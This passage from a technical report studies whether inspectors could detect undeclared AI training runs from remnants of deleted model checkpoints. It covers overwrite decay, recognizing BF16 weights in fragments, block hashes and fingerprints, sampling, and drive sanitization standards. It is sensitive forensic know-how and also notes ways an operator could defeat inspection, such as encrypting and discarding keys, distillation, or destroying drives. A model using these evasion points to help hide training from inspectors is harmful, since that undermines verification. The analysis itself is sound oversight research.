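
*Distributed filesystem forensics* (Martini and Choo, 2014) examined a distributed file system called XtreemFS, and another study looked at the traces that users leave on the clients and servers of Ceph's file system. There appears to be no published test of recovering deleted files from Lustre, BeeGFS, 3FS or Meta's Tectonic, although these are much closer to what inspectors would find in a large AI cluster. No one seems to have deleted a multi-terabyte checkpoint from a distributed file system and measured how much they could rebuild with and without the metadata. A government that wants to rely on such evidence could run this experiment now, with rented equipment and an openly available model.

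### A simple model of overwriting

Suppose a cluster writes W petabytes of new data per day, and the data lands at random in F petabytes of free space. Other files are deleted at the same rate, so F stays constant. In a short time dt, new data will overwrite a given deleted byte with probability W dt / F. The fraction of deleted data that survives after t days is therefore

exp(−Wt / F)

The table shows the result for a 14 TB checkpoint if F is 20 PB and W is 2 PB per day.

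| Days since deletion | Fraction surviving | Amount surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 12.7 TB |
| 10 | 37% | 5.2 TB |
| 30 | 5% | 700 GB |
| 90 | 0.012% | 1.7 GB |

The 2 TB weights file would become incomplete almost at once. If new data overwrote whole 64 MB stripes, the file would lose one of its 31,250 stripes about every 28 seconds. Fragments that could identify the weights would last far longer. The 1.7 GB left after 90 days equals more than 400,000 pieces of 4 KB, and one such piece could be enough for identification.

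These figures are for a single checkpoint, but a long training run leaves many. By the end of the run, deleted checkpoints of the same model might fill most of the free space. If the cluster then wrote 2 PB of unrelated data per day, about 1 PB of old checkpoints would remain after 30 days. That is 71 times the size of one checkpoint, so almost every part of the model would probably survive in some version. After 90 days, only about 2.5 TB would remain, covering roughly 16% of the model.

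An examiner might be able to combine parts from different versions into a usable model. The averaging in K2-Horizon and Llama 3 suggests that checkpoints from nearby steps are compatible, but stitching parts together is different from averaging them, and the surviving parts could come from versions weeks of training apart. The examiner would still need to sort the pieces, and the calculation assumes that they are unencrypted and the drives have not erased them.

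### How fast real clusters write

The ratio of W to F varies widely between clusters. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports 523 checkpoint events in 55 days on a cluster with 504 GPUs and 2 PiB of shared storage. The cluster was training Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights. Even if every event wrote a full checkpoint at 14 bytes per weight, the cluster would have written only about 14 TB per day. Keeping every checkpoint from the 55 days would have taken about a third of its storage.

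Meta trained the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3 with a much larger store of 240 PB on 7,500 servers with flash drives. During 54 days of that run, there were 419 unexpected interruptions. MLCommons used these figures to estimate how often a cluster should save checkpoints. Its rule of thumb is 20 checkpoints for every expected failure, or one every 9.3 minutes for 16,000 GPUs. Lockwood suggests one about every 15 minutes for the same run.

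DeepSeek's cluster typically saved a checkpoint every five minutes. The table applies these intervals to the published storage sizes. The last row is hypothetical because it combines DeepSeek's interval and storage with the trillion-weight example.

| Model | Checkpoint data per day | Shared storage | Days to write the full capacity once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open, 102 billion weights | Up to 14 TB | 2.25 PB | About 165 |
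| Llama 3, 405 billion weights, saved every 9.3 minutes | 0.8 PB | 240 PB | About 290 |
| One trillion weights, saved every 5 minutes to 3FS | 4 PB | 22 PB | 5.5 |

MLCommons estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs training a trillion-weight model would need to save a checkpoint every 1.5 minutes, or more than 14 PB per day. If all of that went to shared storage, even a very large system would soon reuse its free space. Lockwood's data suggests that much of it would stay on local flash instead, since only about 0.4 PB of checkpoints per day reached shared storage in the 800-billion-weight run. Remnants would then last longer on the shared system than the saving interval suggests, but disappear faster from the training machines.

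These estimates count only checkpoints. Training data, logs and other users' files would add to W, and the free space would usually be much smaller than the full capacity. Inspectors would need the cluster's write statistics to make a useful estimate.

### Why real overwriting is not random

File systems choose free space by rules, not at random. Some work through it in order, then start again. With F at 20 PB and W at 2 PB per day, a deleted checkpoint on such a system would survive until the writing reached it, at most ten days later. A system that preferred recently freed space might overwrite the checkpoint within the hour but leave older remnants elsewhere intact for months. Most systems also try to balance the load among servers, so some drives may lose their share of the checkpoint sooner than others.

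The write rate, W, also changes. If the operator stopped training after deleting the checkpoint and W fell from 2 PB to 0.1 PB per day, modeled survival would fall to 5% after 600 days instead of 30. If the cluster immediately began another large run, W could stay at 2 PB per day without anyone intending to destroy evidence.

Garbage collection on a flash drive can erase deleted pages before the host writes new data to the same addresses. Zoned flash drives instead leave much of the space management to the host's software, which has to reset a whole zone before it can reuse any of it. A deleted checkpoint therefore stays in place while its zone also contains a file that someone wants to keep, unless the software copies that file elsewhere.

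Chu and Yang measured this on an emulated drive with 64 zones. Under heavy load, deleted data took up an average of 3.7 zones with an established method of placing files and 1.1 zones with their own method, which groups checkpoints due for deletion at about the same time. Better storage management is meant to make saving faster, but it would also leave inspectors with less deleted data.

Some remnants can last much longer than the model predicts. A file system may reserve a block for a growing file but never fill it. In ext4, a common Linux file system, the block's old contents can remain because ext4 does not clear blocks when it reserves them. These leftovers are too small and scattered to provide a usable AI model, but a few kilobytes could identify one.

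### Measured decay of deleted files

There is little experimental data to compare with the formula. In *Deleted File Persistence on Digital Media*, Jones and Khan (2017) studied what determines how long deleted files last and whether a model could predict it. They copy an entire drive at intervals, note which sectors belonged to files deleted between the first two copies, and count how many of those sectors are unchanged in each later copy. The counts form a decay curve.

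Khan (2017) writes in *Identifying Factors Affecting Deleted File Persistence Through Empirical Study and Analysis* that deleted contents may stay intact for days, months or even years if the file system does not write to that location. The formula allows for all of these durations, depending on W and F, so this range does not test it. In more informative experiments on a digital camera's memory card, the decay of deleted files depended on the sizes of both the deleted and the new files, how often overwriting occurred, and how the card divided its space. The formula includes only the total amount of new data and the free space, so it leaves out factors that matter even on a simple device.

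In an extreme case, flash tests by Wei and colleagues found that most of the deleted data survived 100 overwrites of a drive's free space, while the formula would predict that almost none would survive.

Khan later studied hard drives with Jones and another colleague. Their abstract, which StorageNewsletter (2023) reprinted, describes research on the factors behind persistence as limited. None of these experiments tested anything like a cluster that deletes several terabytes at a time from hundreds of drives and immediately writes several more.

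Inspectors could fill part of this gap with a test. With an operator's permission, they could write files with a known random pattern to a working cluster, delete them in the usual way and search a sample of drives an hour, a day and a week later. This would show how quickly deleted data disappears with that combination of file system, drives and workload. They would need to repeat the test after any major change to the cluster, since a software update could alter where it puts new data.

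## Recognizing model weights in fragments, and how much to sample

In the overwriting example, 1.7 GB of a 14 TB checkpoint remained 90 days after deletion, scattered across the cluster in small pieces. Nobody could run a model from these pieces. To use them as evidence, inspectors would have to find them among petabytes of other data, recognize them as weights and work out which model they came from.

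### The pattern in a 16-bit weight

Most recent language models store their weights in a 16-bit format called BF16. As Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, explain, it uses one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction. The value of the weight is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction/128)

A weight of 0.02, for example, has sign 0, exponent 121 and fraction 36, since 2⁻⁶ × (1 + 36/128) is about 0.02.

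The exponent sets the rough size of the number, and each step up doubles it. Eight bits allow 256 exponents, but Zhang and colleagues found only about 40 in the models they examined. *ZipNN* (Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 12 most common exponents cover almost 99.9% of the weights in a language model, and that the distribution is very similar from one model to the next.

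A normal distribution explains most of this. The table shows the results for weights drawn from one with a standard deviation of 1/64.

| Size of the weight, ignoring its sign | Exponent | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 to 1/16 | 122 | 4.5% |
| 1/64 to 1/32 | 121 | 27.2% |
| 1/128 to 1/64 | 120 | 30.0% |
| 1/256 to 1/128 | 119 | 18.6% |
| 1/512 to 1/256 | 118 | 9.8% |
| 1/1,024 to 1/512 | 117 | 5.0% |
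| 1/2,048 to 1/1,024 | 116 | 2.5% |
| Anything else | Other | 2.5% |

Entropy measures how predictable the exponent is. It is the average number of bits needed to record a value if common values get short codes, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each value. The shares in the table give about 2.5 bits, although the format reserves eight. Measurements on real models are close to this. Zhang and colleagues found about 2.6 bits, *ZipServ* (2026) reports 2.57 to 2.74 for three language models, and *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.69 to 3.35. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) derives an upper limit of about 2.67 bits for weights with a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

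The sign and fraction of a BF16 weight look almost random, and the exponent carries about 2.6 bits of information, so each weight carries about 1 + 2.6 + 7 = 10.6 bits. A 4 KB block of 2,048 weights carries nearly 22,000 bits, more than enough to identify it.

An examiner could see the pattern without special software. On ordinary servers, the second byte of each weight holds the sign and the top seven bits of the exponent. With the spread in the table, 97.5% of these bytes take one of eight values, or about 2,000 of the 2,048 in a block. In a block of encrypted data, only about 64 would take one of those eight values, give or take 8. The eight values differ somewhat between layers, but the examiner only has to check whether a small group of values dominates.

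However, this pattern is poor evidence that a model has been trained. Bravo and colleagues tracked the exponents of four small models over their first 1,000 updates from a random start, and the exponents' entropy stayed fairly stable with the AdamW and Muon optimizers. An untrained model would therefore give much the same result on this test.

### Formats with less pattern

A checkpoint's master copy and running averages use 32-bit numbers. These have the same eight-bit exponent as BF16 but a much longer fraction, so the pattern appears in every fourth byte. Hershcovitch and colleagues compressed BF16 models to about 67% of their original size, but 32-bit models only to about 83%.

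The optimizer's average of squared gradients should be easier to spot, because squares are never negative. All 1,024 numbers in a 4 KB block of it would have the same sign bit, whereas about half the numbers in a block of ordinary weights are negative. Other data can also consist entirely of positive numbers, and there seems to be no published test of this idea. A test would be worthwhile because optimizer state is better evidence of training than weights are.

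Finished models often use fewer bits per weight. Heilper and Singer (2025), in *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, looked for patterns in eight-bit and four-bit formats. An eight-bit copy of a Llama model with 70 billion weights compressed to 83% of its original size, so some pattern remained, though the paper elsewhere gives a range of 55% to 70% for eight-bit weights. The four-bit values looked close to uniformly random and hardly compressed.

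Four-bit formats also store a scale factor for every small group of weights, and these factors do have a pattern. In a four-bit copy of DeepSeek-R1, they took up 39 GB of 395 GB. An examiner who saw only the other 356 GB could easily mistake it for encrypted data. A more sensitive test than compression might find a slight bias in several megabytes of this data, but probably not in a single 4 KB block.

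Well-encrypted data has no detectable pattern at any length, and compressed data has almost none. Garfinkel, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *Using purpose-built functions and block hashes*, built a test to tell compressed blocks from encrypted ones. It mistook encrypted data for compressed data only 95 times in about 1.3 million blocks, but it recognized only 21% of the compressed blocks at 4 KB. If a cluster compressed its checkpoints before saving them, most fragments would look encrypted even if they weren't.

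### What is lost without the header

Developers commonly distribute weights in the safetensors format, which puts a plain-text header at the start of each file. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the header lists the name, number format, shape and position of every tensor (a block of numbers that belong together, such as one layer's weight matrix). An inspector who recovered all the headers could calculate from the shapes exactly how many weights the model had, without recovering any of them.

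Headers are only kilobytes long, so few survive heavy overwriting. Suppose a 2 TB model is split into 400 files of 5 GB. If 0.012% of the data survives at random, as it did after 90 days in the earlier example, the expected number of surviving headers is 0.05. An ordinary text search would find any header that did survive, which is the one advantage of looking for them.

Without a header, the examiner has to guess the number format from the pattern. The examiner also can't tell from the fragment which layer it came from, how wide the matrix was or how large the model was. A header without weights would show what kind of model was there but not which one, because a fine-tuned model usually has the same tensor names and shapes as the public model it was made from.

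### Sorting fragments by type

Forensic researchers have worked for years on identifying a file's type from a fragment taken from its middle. *Fragments-Expert* (2020) cites a classifier that is 73.4% accurate across 38 file types, and *FiFTy* (2019) uses a neural network on 4,096-byte fragments.

Tests built for a single format do better. Garfinkel and colleagues wrote one for JPEG pictures that looks for blocks that seem random but contain a particular pair of bytes more often than chance would produce. It was right on 99.3% of 30 million blocks. A test for BF16 weights could probably match that on most kinds of file, since their pattern runs through the whole block.

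Other data on an AI cluster would be harder to rule out. When a language model runs, it keeps intermediate results for each word in a key-value cache, and some systems move these caches to flash drives when memory runs short. Heilper and Singer found that the caches have the same kind of skewed exponents as weights. *Embedding Compression via Spherical Coordinates* (2026) describes compressible exponents in embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent documents. A company could have terabytes of caches and embeddings without ever having trained a model.

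Even low error rates are also a problem at this scale. The JPEG test wrongly accepted 0.5% of non-JPEG blocks. A 100 PB cluster has about 24 trillion blocks of 4 KB, so a test with the same error rate would produce more than 100 billion false positives. Recognizing a fragment's type is therefore useful mainly for deciding which fragments to compare with known models.

### Matching exact copies

The usual way to find a known file is to compare hashes, which are checksums that change completely after even a tiny change to the data. Whole-file hashes are therefore useless for recognizing damaged files. *TensorDex* (2026) notes that if even one byte differs between two versions, their hashes show nothing of what they still have in common.

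In *Distinct Sector Hashes for Target File Detection* (2012), Young, Foster and colleagues instead hash each small block of a known file and look for the same hashes among the blocks of a drive. This works if the blocks are distinct, meaning that they occur only in copies of the file. Among nearly a million files from US government websites, 99.5% of 4 KB blocks appeared only once. For malware the figure was 89.5%, partly because programs in the same family share code. The most common block in every collection contained only zeros.

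Weights carry so much information that nearly all blocks of them should be distinct. A 2 TB model has 488 million blocks of 4 KB, and a list of their 16-byte hashes takes up 7.8 GB, which fits in the memory of a good laptop. With 16-byte hashes, the chance of any accidental match in a 100 PB cluster is far below one in a trillion. The operator could also hand over hashes of its declared models without revealing the weights.

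Hash matching works only if the blocks start in the same places, and a header a few bytes longer shifts all the weights after it. The examiner can get around this by trying every possible starting point, which takes more computing but no more evidence. Further training is harder to work around. If it changed just 1% of the weights, the chance that a block of 2,048 weights stayed unchanged would be 0.99²⁰⁴⁸, or about one in a billion. Hashes therefore identify one saved version of a model, plus any layers that are unchanged in later versions.

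Examiners also have to check a match against public models. *ZipLLM* (2025) reports that about 1.18 million of the 5.6 million model files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were exact duplicates of others. Most of the repeated pieces in the remaining files were tensors shared by related models, so a match may identify only a model family.

Hugging Face held 12 PB of models in August 2024, according to Hershcovitch and colleagues. A list of hashes for all of it would take about 47 TB. The site has grown a great deal since, but a government could still afford to build the list and keep it up to date.

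### Matching models that have changed

If the weights have changed a little, an examiner can measure how closely they correlate with a reference instead of looking for an exact match. Bin Adil and Aamir compared samples from Nous-Hermes, a model fine-tuned from Llama 2, with the same positions in Llama 2. The similarity was 0.9998, where 1 means identical apart from a constant positive factor. A four-bit copy of another model, Mistral, scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

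In principle, this should work on a single block. If weights are independent, the correlation between 2,048 of them and 2,048 from an unrelated model will typically be within about 0.02 of zero. Even if the examiner tried the block at every position in a trillion-weight reference, the best accidental match would be only about 0.16, so a lightly fine-tuned copy would stand out. Some tensors contain nearly constant numbers and would need separate treatment. Nobody seems to have tried this on blocks recovered from a drive.

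Published tests of whether two models share an origin use far more data. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of the hidden units in each layer. A layer has thousands of these units, and their order doesn't affect the model's output. If two models started from separate random weights, their similar units would be in the same order only by chance. The test takes a weight matrix with one row per unit, pairs each row with the most similar row in the other model, and checks whether the paired rows are in the same order. It then combines the results for all layers into a p-value, which is the probability that independent models would match at least this closely.

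Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design, or 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One of the models had trained on another 750 billion tokens since splitting from its parent. The inspector sets the false-positive rate by choosing the p-value cutoff, so a cutoff of one in a million would wrongly link about one in a million unrelated pairs.

Training on the same data does not cause a false match. The researchers trained two models on one dataset from different random starts and applied four tests at four stages. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many tests. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), which used a different method, reports that a trained model keeps a detectable trace of its random starting weights, and that using the same data in the same order does not make models with different starts look alike.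 If operators had to declare the starting weights of every run, inspectors could check whether a recovered working model came from any of the declared weights.

| Method | What inspectors need from the suspect model | Errors on unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Block hashes, as in Young and colleagues | One intact 4 KB block of an unchanged copy | Practically none if the block is distinct |
| Weight test, Zhu and colleagues | Whole matrices in their original order, about 90 MB each for seven billion weights | Set by the chosen threshold |
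| Activation test, Zhu and colleagues | Layers complete enough to run | Close to chance on 141 unrelated pairs |
| Sampled fingerprint, Bin Adil and Aamir | 100 to 300 MB from chosen positions, plus the headers | 0 of 107 |

The weight test combined matrices from 32 layers, about 2.9 GB or a fifth of the model. Reordering the hidden units would defeat it. The activation test still works after reordering and even some design changes because it compares how the layers respond to the same inputs, but it requires functioning layers.

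The sampled fingerprint uses only 1% or 2% of a 15 GB file, but Bin Adil and Aamir's software reads specific positions and needs the headers to find them. Random fragments of a partly destroyed model would therefore be no substitute, even if they added up to 300 MB. The absence of errors in 107 comparisons is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%, which is too high for an accusation against a government.

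A 2025 dispute shows why the comparison with unrelated models matters. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the spread of weights in each layer had a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied it. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that unrelated pairs score roughly 0.3 to 0.7 on this measure, so 0.927 is less striking than it seems. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) also warns that independently trained models can share one of the features researchers have used to identify related models.

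### What a match would prove

The most likely innocent explanation for a fragment of model weights is that somebody downloaded the model. Bravo and colleagues cite about two billion downloads of the Qwen family in the first seven months of 2026, so a fragment of Qwen on a data center's drives is little reason for suspicion.

A private fine-tune of a public model is a little harder to explain away, but fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computing used in the original training. Zhu and colleagues' tests cannot distinguish a fine-tuned model from a sibling with the same ancestor. They also treat a distilled model, trained to imitate another model's output, as independent if it began from its own random weights. A company could therefore have used a forbidden model as a teacher without leaving any sign in the distilled model's weights.

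If the fragments don't match any public or declared model, even approximately, and inspectors have ruled out caches and embeddings, they would have good reason to suspect an undeclared model. They could also estimate its minimum size from the amount of data. For example, 500 GB of BF16 weights with no repetition would imply a model with at least 250 billion weights, unless the data came from several models or several versions of one.

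Several versions of the same model would be a valuable find. Hershcovitch and colleagues note that all the weights keep changing during training, but fewer of their bits change as it goes on. Heilper and Singer compared successive checkpoints of an open model called Amber and could compress the differences to as little as 38% of the original size. Two almost identical blocks could therefore well be the same part of a model at two points in training. An examiner can compare them without a reference model. A match would not be conclusive evidence that the model was trained there, since Amber's developers and several others have published their intermediate checkpoints for anyone to download.

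Even the best match doesn't show how much computing the operator used, because a fragment doesn't contain the number of active weights or training tokens. A checkpoint from 1% of the way through Kimi K2's training would have taken a hundredth of the computing of the full run, but its blocks would have the same format and much the same spread of exponents as the final checkpoint's. To work out the computing used, inspectors would still need a surviving step counter or log, or records from outside the storage system.

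### Random sampling

Inspectors may not have to read a whole cluster to find a remnant. Suppose recognizable remnants fill a fraction f of the storage, and the inspectors read n blocks chosen at random. Each block misses with probability 1 − f, so all of them miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one piece is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When f, the fraction of blocks that hold weights, is small, inspectors must sample about 3/f random blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. If 1 TB of weights remains in a 100 PB cluster, f is 0.00001 and the inspectors need to read about 300,000 blocks, which is only 1.2 GB at 4 KB per block.

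(The formula assumes that inspectors might pick the same block twice. Garfinkel and colleagues and Young and colleagues use the exact version without repeats, but at these sizes the difference is negligible.)

| Recognizable data left in 100 PB | Blocks needed for a 95% chance | Data to read |
|---|---|---|
| 14 TB | 21,400 | 88 MB |
| 1 TB | 300,000 | 1.2 GB |
| 1.7 GB | 176 million | 720 GB |
| 1 MB | 300 billion | 1.2 PB |

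Sampling only the free space would make the search faster. If the cluster had 20 PB free and all the remnants were in that space, the 1 TB case would require sampling 60,000 blocks instead of 300,000. This would also avoid most of the models the operator openly keeps, which could otherwise dominate the result.

The inspectors have to recognize a block from the checkpoint when they sample it. In the 1 TB case, 300,000 blocks would include three from the checkpoint on average. A test as good as the JPEG one would add about 1,600 false alarms, so sampling really needs a list of hashes or a reference model. Three hits are also too few to estimate how much data is left. An estimate within about 10% would take around 100 hits, which means reading about 10 million blocks (41 GB).

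Reading a small sample is quick. Young and colleagues estimate that a hard drive can perform about 300 random reads per second. If the 100 PB were on 5,000 drives of 20 TB, reading the 60 blocks needed from each would take a fraction of a second. But random reading is inefficient for large samples. Penrose et al. (2015) cite a benchmark in which a fast hard drive read 200 MB per second sequentially but only 3 MB per second at random. At those speeds, reading the whole drive sequentially is faster once a sample exceeds about 1.5% of it. The sample in the last row of the table is close to that threshold.

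### When sampling fails

The formula covers only remnants that the inspectors can read and recognize. If the operator encrypted the checkpoint and destroyed the key, the inspectors could not identify any piece of it. Nor could they identify deleted pages on a flash drive that returns zeros for them. In both cases f is effectively zero, and a larger sample doesn't help. A clean result from 300,000 blocks would mean that there was probably less than 1 TB of readable, recognizable weights in the places the inspectors sampled, but it would not show that no model had been there.

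Young and colleagues point out that it makes no difference whether the remnants are scattered or clustered, as long as every block is equally likely to be selected. Inspectors might not be able to sample that way. If each drive has to be unplugged and taken to a laboratory, they will pick a few drives and read those thoroughly, and then clustering matters a great deal.

Suppose the inspectors choose 50 of the 5,000 drives at random. If the 1 TB is spread over all the drives, each holds about 200 MB of it, so any drive they pick will contain some. If it is spread over 300 drives, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of those. If it is all on one drive, their chance is 1%, however carefully they read the 50. Parallel file systems help because they normally spread a large file over many drives. Local flash drives in the training machines do not help in this way, and the inspectors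 cannot sample a drive that somebody has already removed.

Inspectors can improve their odds by choosing some drives deliberately. File-system records might show which servers held the checkpoint, and drives that the operator recently replaced or reformatted deserve extra attention. Inspectors should also pick some drives at random, in case the operator has arranged the records to mislead them.

### Copying the whole cluster

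A full copy would capture even a single surviving block visible through the host interface, and inspectors could search it again later if they obtained a new reference model. In 2012, Young and colleagues allowed about 200 minutes to read a 1 TB drive. Drive capacities have since grown faster than read speeds, and reading a 20 TB drive now takes about 22 hours, roughly as long as overwriting it.

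| Way of copying 100 PB | Time |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 drives at once | 22 hours |
| 100 drives at a time | 46 days |
| Over one network link at 100 gigabits per second | 93 days |

The option in the first row would require 5,000 blank drives of the same size and a way to connect them all. The other two are more realistic, but the cluster would have to stop writing for weeks, because new writes would destroy the remnants during the copying. Few operators would agree to such a long pause, and the secrets in a full copy would give them another reason to refuse.

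As a compromise, each server could hash all its blocks, check the hashes against the 7.8 GB list and report only the matches. This would need no blank drives and, with enough processing power, would take about as long as copying all the drives in parallel. It would find only exact copies of models for which the inspectors already had hashes, so it suits a search for a known model better than a search for a secret one. The inspectors would also rely on the operator's servers to return what is really on the drives. They could test this by removing a few drives at random and reading them on their own equipment.

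## Sanitization standards and physically destroyed drives

Inspectors can only sample or copy drives that are still in place. An operator may already have wiped the drives with a dedicated command or sent them to a contractor for crushing or burning. Companies do both for ordinary reasons, and several organizations publish rules for doing so. These rules are useful evidence because the storage engineers, intelligence agencies and others who wrote them had to judge which methods would defeat a well-funded laboratory.

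Those judgments include a safety margin, because wasting some usable drives is better than risking a leak of secrets. For example, the memory chips that Halderman and colleagues tested kept their contents for several seconds at room temperature, but the US National Security Agency (NSA)'s *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) requires an hour without power. Inspectors therefore can't assume that a sanitization method leaves data recoverable just because a standard rejects it.

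### Clear, purge and destroy

Chandramouli and Hibbard's guidance for NIST, whose final version replaced a 2014 edition in September 2025, divides sanitization into three methods.

Under NIST's definitions, an owner clears a drive by overwriting every address the computer can use, or by resetting the drive to its factory state if it can't be overwritten. This protects against someone who reads the drive through the host interface. Purging makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory but may leave the drive reusable. Purge techniques include the built-in commands for block erase and cryptographic erase, which also reach areas that ordinary writes miss. Destroying a drive makes recovery equally infeasible and also leaves the drive unable to store data. A drive that no longer starts doesn't necessarily meet this definition.

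Inspectors have the best chance of recovering data from a cleared flash drive, since its spare blocks may still hold old data. They should expect to recover nothing after a successful purge or destruction.

Connolly reports in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the erasure-software company Blancco, that the final text recommends purging instead of clearing where possible. It recommends destruction for highly sensitive data on drives that are leaving the organization. An AI company would probably classify its model weights as highly sensitive, so it could destroy the drives and truthfully say it was following NIST's advice. But in the withdrawn July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise owners to check record-retention rules before sanitizing anything, so an operator that had agreed to keep its checkpoints could not use the guidance as an excuse for destroying them.

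Laboratory evidence shows that one complete overwrite of a hard drive's sectors is enough to defeat recovery, though many people still believe that several passes are needed. Both the draft and the final version are consistent with this evidence. The draft says owners should avoid schemes with up to 39 passes because they add very little protection. The final wording is milder. Connolly reports that multiple passes are unnecessary for clearing some media, and that owners who want more assurance should purge or destroy the media.

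The 2014 edition had instructions for each type of device. According to NIST's announcement, Chandramouli and Hibbard's final text leaves nearly all such detail, apart from cryptographic erase, to other documents. Owners can follow IEEE 2883, NSA's specifications or any standard their organization has approved. IEEE 2883, published in 2022, sets requirements for particular media and interfaces. A 2025 companion, IEEE 2883.1, helps organizations choose a method.

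Because of the third option, inspectors can't determine what happened to a drive from a claim that the operator followed NIST's guidance. They need to know which standard and technique the operator used.

The standards are also still changing. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026) lists a revision of IEEE 2883 and new standards for cloud storage and for purge and destruction techniques. Its open questions include how clearing differs from purging and what counts as "proof" of sanitization.

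### Verification and validation

NIST distinguishes verification from validation, which people often confuse. Verification means checking whether the sanitization technique finished properly, while validation means judging whether it removed the data, given the type of drive and the sensitivity of the information.

A technique can pass the first check and fail the second. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft gives the examples of a degausser used on a flash drive and a shredder that works normally but produces pieces 50% larger than the organization allows.

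Verifying a clear or purge command may involve only reading the tool's completion status and checking for errors. Suhler (2023), in *The IEEE Security in Storage Working Group*, notes that IEEE 2883 defines both full and sampling verification, but the NIST draft describes elaborate sampling of a drive's contents as unnecessary unless the organization requires it. A certificate can therefore depend entirely on the drive's own report of success, which was false for one of the drives that Wei and colleagues tested. Inspectors should read the contents of a few certified drives if any still exist.

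### Ways to destroy a drive

The standards disagree about physical destruction, partly because they use the same words differently.

| Method | NIST guidance | IEEE 2883 | NSA, for ordinary hard drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shredding or pulverizing | Only for the least sensitive data | Obsolete | Shredding only after degaussing |
| Disintegrating | Destroys | Destroys, in Suhler's list | Approved, to 2 mm or less |
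| Melting | Destroys | Destroys | Not among the methods named |
| Incinerating | Destroys | Destroys | Approved, above 670 °C |
| Degaussing | Does not currently count as destruction | Allowed with precautions | Approved if followed by bending the platters |

The advice against shredding and pulverizing was in NIST's draft, and Connolly reports that it is also in the final text. Hatfield (2022), an engineer at the drive maker Seagate who edited the IEEE standard, explains in *IEEE Std 2883* that storage is now so dense that small particles can still hold significant amounts of data. Both sources have some stake in the advice, since Blancco sells an alternative to shredding and Hatfield argues for reusing drives, but the argument about density is easy to check.

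NSA currently requires a disintegrated hard drive to be reduced to particles with edges no longer than 2 mm. In the NIST draft, disintegration leaves little or nothing recognizable, while shredding cuts media into small particles. A machine that meets NSA's limit for disintegration might therefore count as a shredder under the NIST draft. Inspectors who see "disintegrated" on a certificate should ask for the particle size.

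NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) already used the 2 mm figure. It also highly recommended bending the platters after degaussing, and bending them is now mandatory. In October 2025, NSA's list of approved machines included one hard-drive disintegrator (NSA, 2025), but the equivalent table from April 2026 is empty (NSA, 2026). NSA gives no reason there, so the empty table is not evidence that anyone has learned to recover data from 2 mm particles.

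NSA has stricter rules for heat-assisted drives and currently approves only incineration above 670 °C. It doesn't explain the temperature, though aluminum, a common platter material, melts at 660 °C. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn in the draft that existing degaussers may be too weak for some newer drives, and that degaussing can break a device without removing its data.

Inspectors should therefore not rule out a dead drive just because it has been degaussed. If it is a heat-assisted drive and its platters are still flat, the magnetic pattern may be intact. Inspectors can recognize heat-assisted drives sold in the United States by their labels, which must carry one of two laser safety statements, according to NSA's manual.

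Hybrid drives, which combine platters with flash, may also retain data. The manual requires separate treatment of the circuit board because hard drives made for large organizations after 2012 may be hybrids. After a hybrid is degaussed, the flash chips on its board could still hold data, though usually only a small part of what was on the drive.

NSA's rules apply to its own staff and contractors. A private AI company not bound by them might use cruder methods, especially in a hurry. Hatfield mentions people scratching platters with a screwdriver or shooting drives with a shotgun, neither of which counts as sanitization. According to the NIST draft, a bullet hole may leave parts of the media readable with advanced laboratory techniques.

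### How much data a particle holds

A square inch is about 645 square millimeters. At 1.2 terabits per square inch, one side of a 2 mm square of platter holds

(1.2 × 10¹² × 4) / 645 ≈ 7.4 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.93 GB.

That is room for 465 million 16-bit weights, less a little space for error correction and the markers that guide the head. The other side of the platter can hold the same amount. With the bit length and track width of a 2009 drive, the same square would have held about 0.4 GB.

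However, drives write along circular tracks, so the 0.93 GB would consist of short pieces of many tracks rather than one continuous piece of a file. Bits 12 nanometers long on tracks 45 nanometers apart would give the density above. A track halfway across a 3.5-inch platter, about 210 mm long, would then hold 2.2 MB. Cutting the platter into 2 mm squares would divide that track among about 100 of them, so each square would contain roughly 1% of the data on each of 44,000 tracks.

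A 4 KB sector on such a track is about 0.4 mm long. The table shows how much data would survive on one side of a square particle if the cuts ran along and across the tracks.

| Edge of particle | Data on one side | Whole 4 KB sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 23 GB | 5.4 million |
| 2 mm | 0.93 GB | 180,000 |
| 0.5 mm | 58 MB | 3,000 |
| 0.3 mm | 21 MB | None |

The drive's error correction normally needs the whole sector, so data is much harder to decode from particles shorter than 0.4 mm.

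Cutting drives into particles is very effective at preventing usable recovery. One 64 MB stripe from a parallel file system would fill about 30 neighboring tracks and end up on about 100 particles. To reassemble a 2 TB model, an examiner would have to find the right particles from many drives and put their contents in order.

Identification requires much less data, and a single sector could be enough. Each of those 100 particles would still hold about 120 whole sectors of the stripe.

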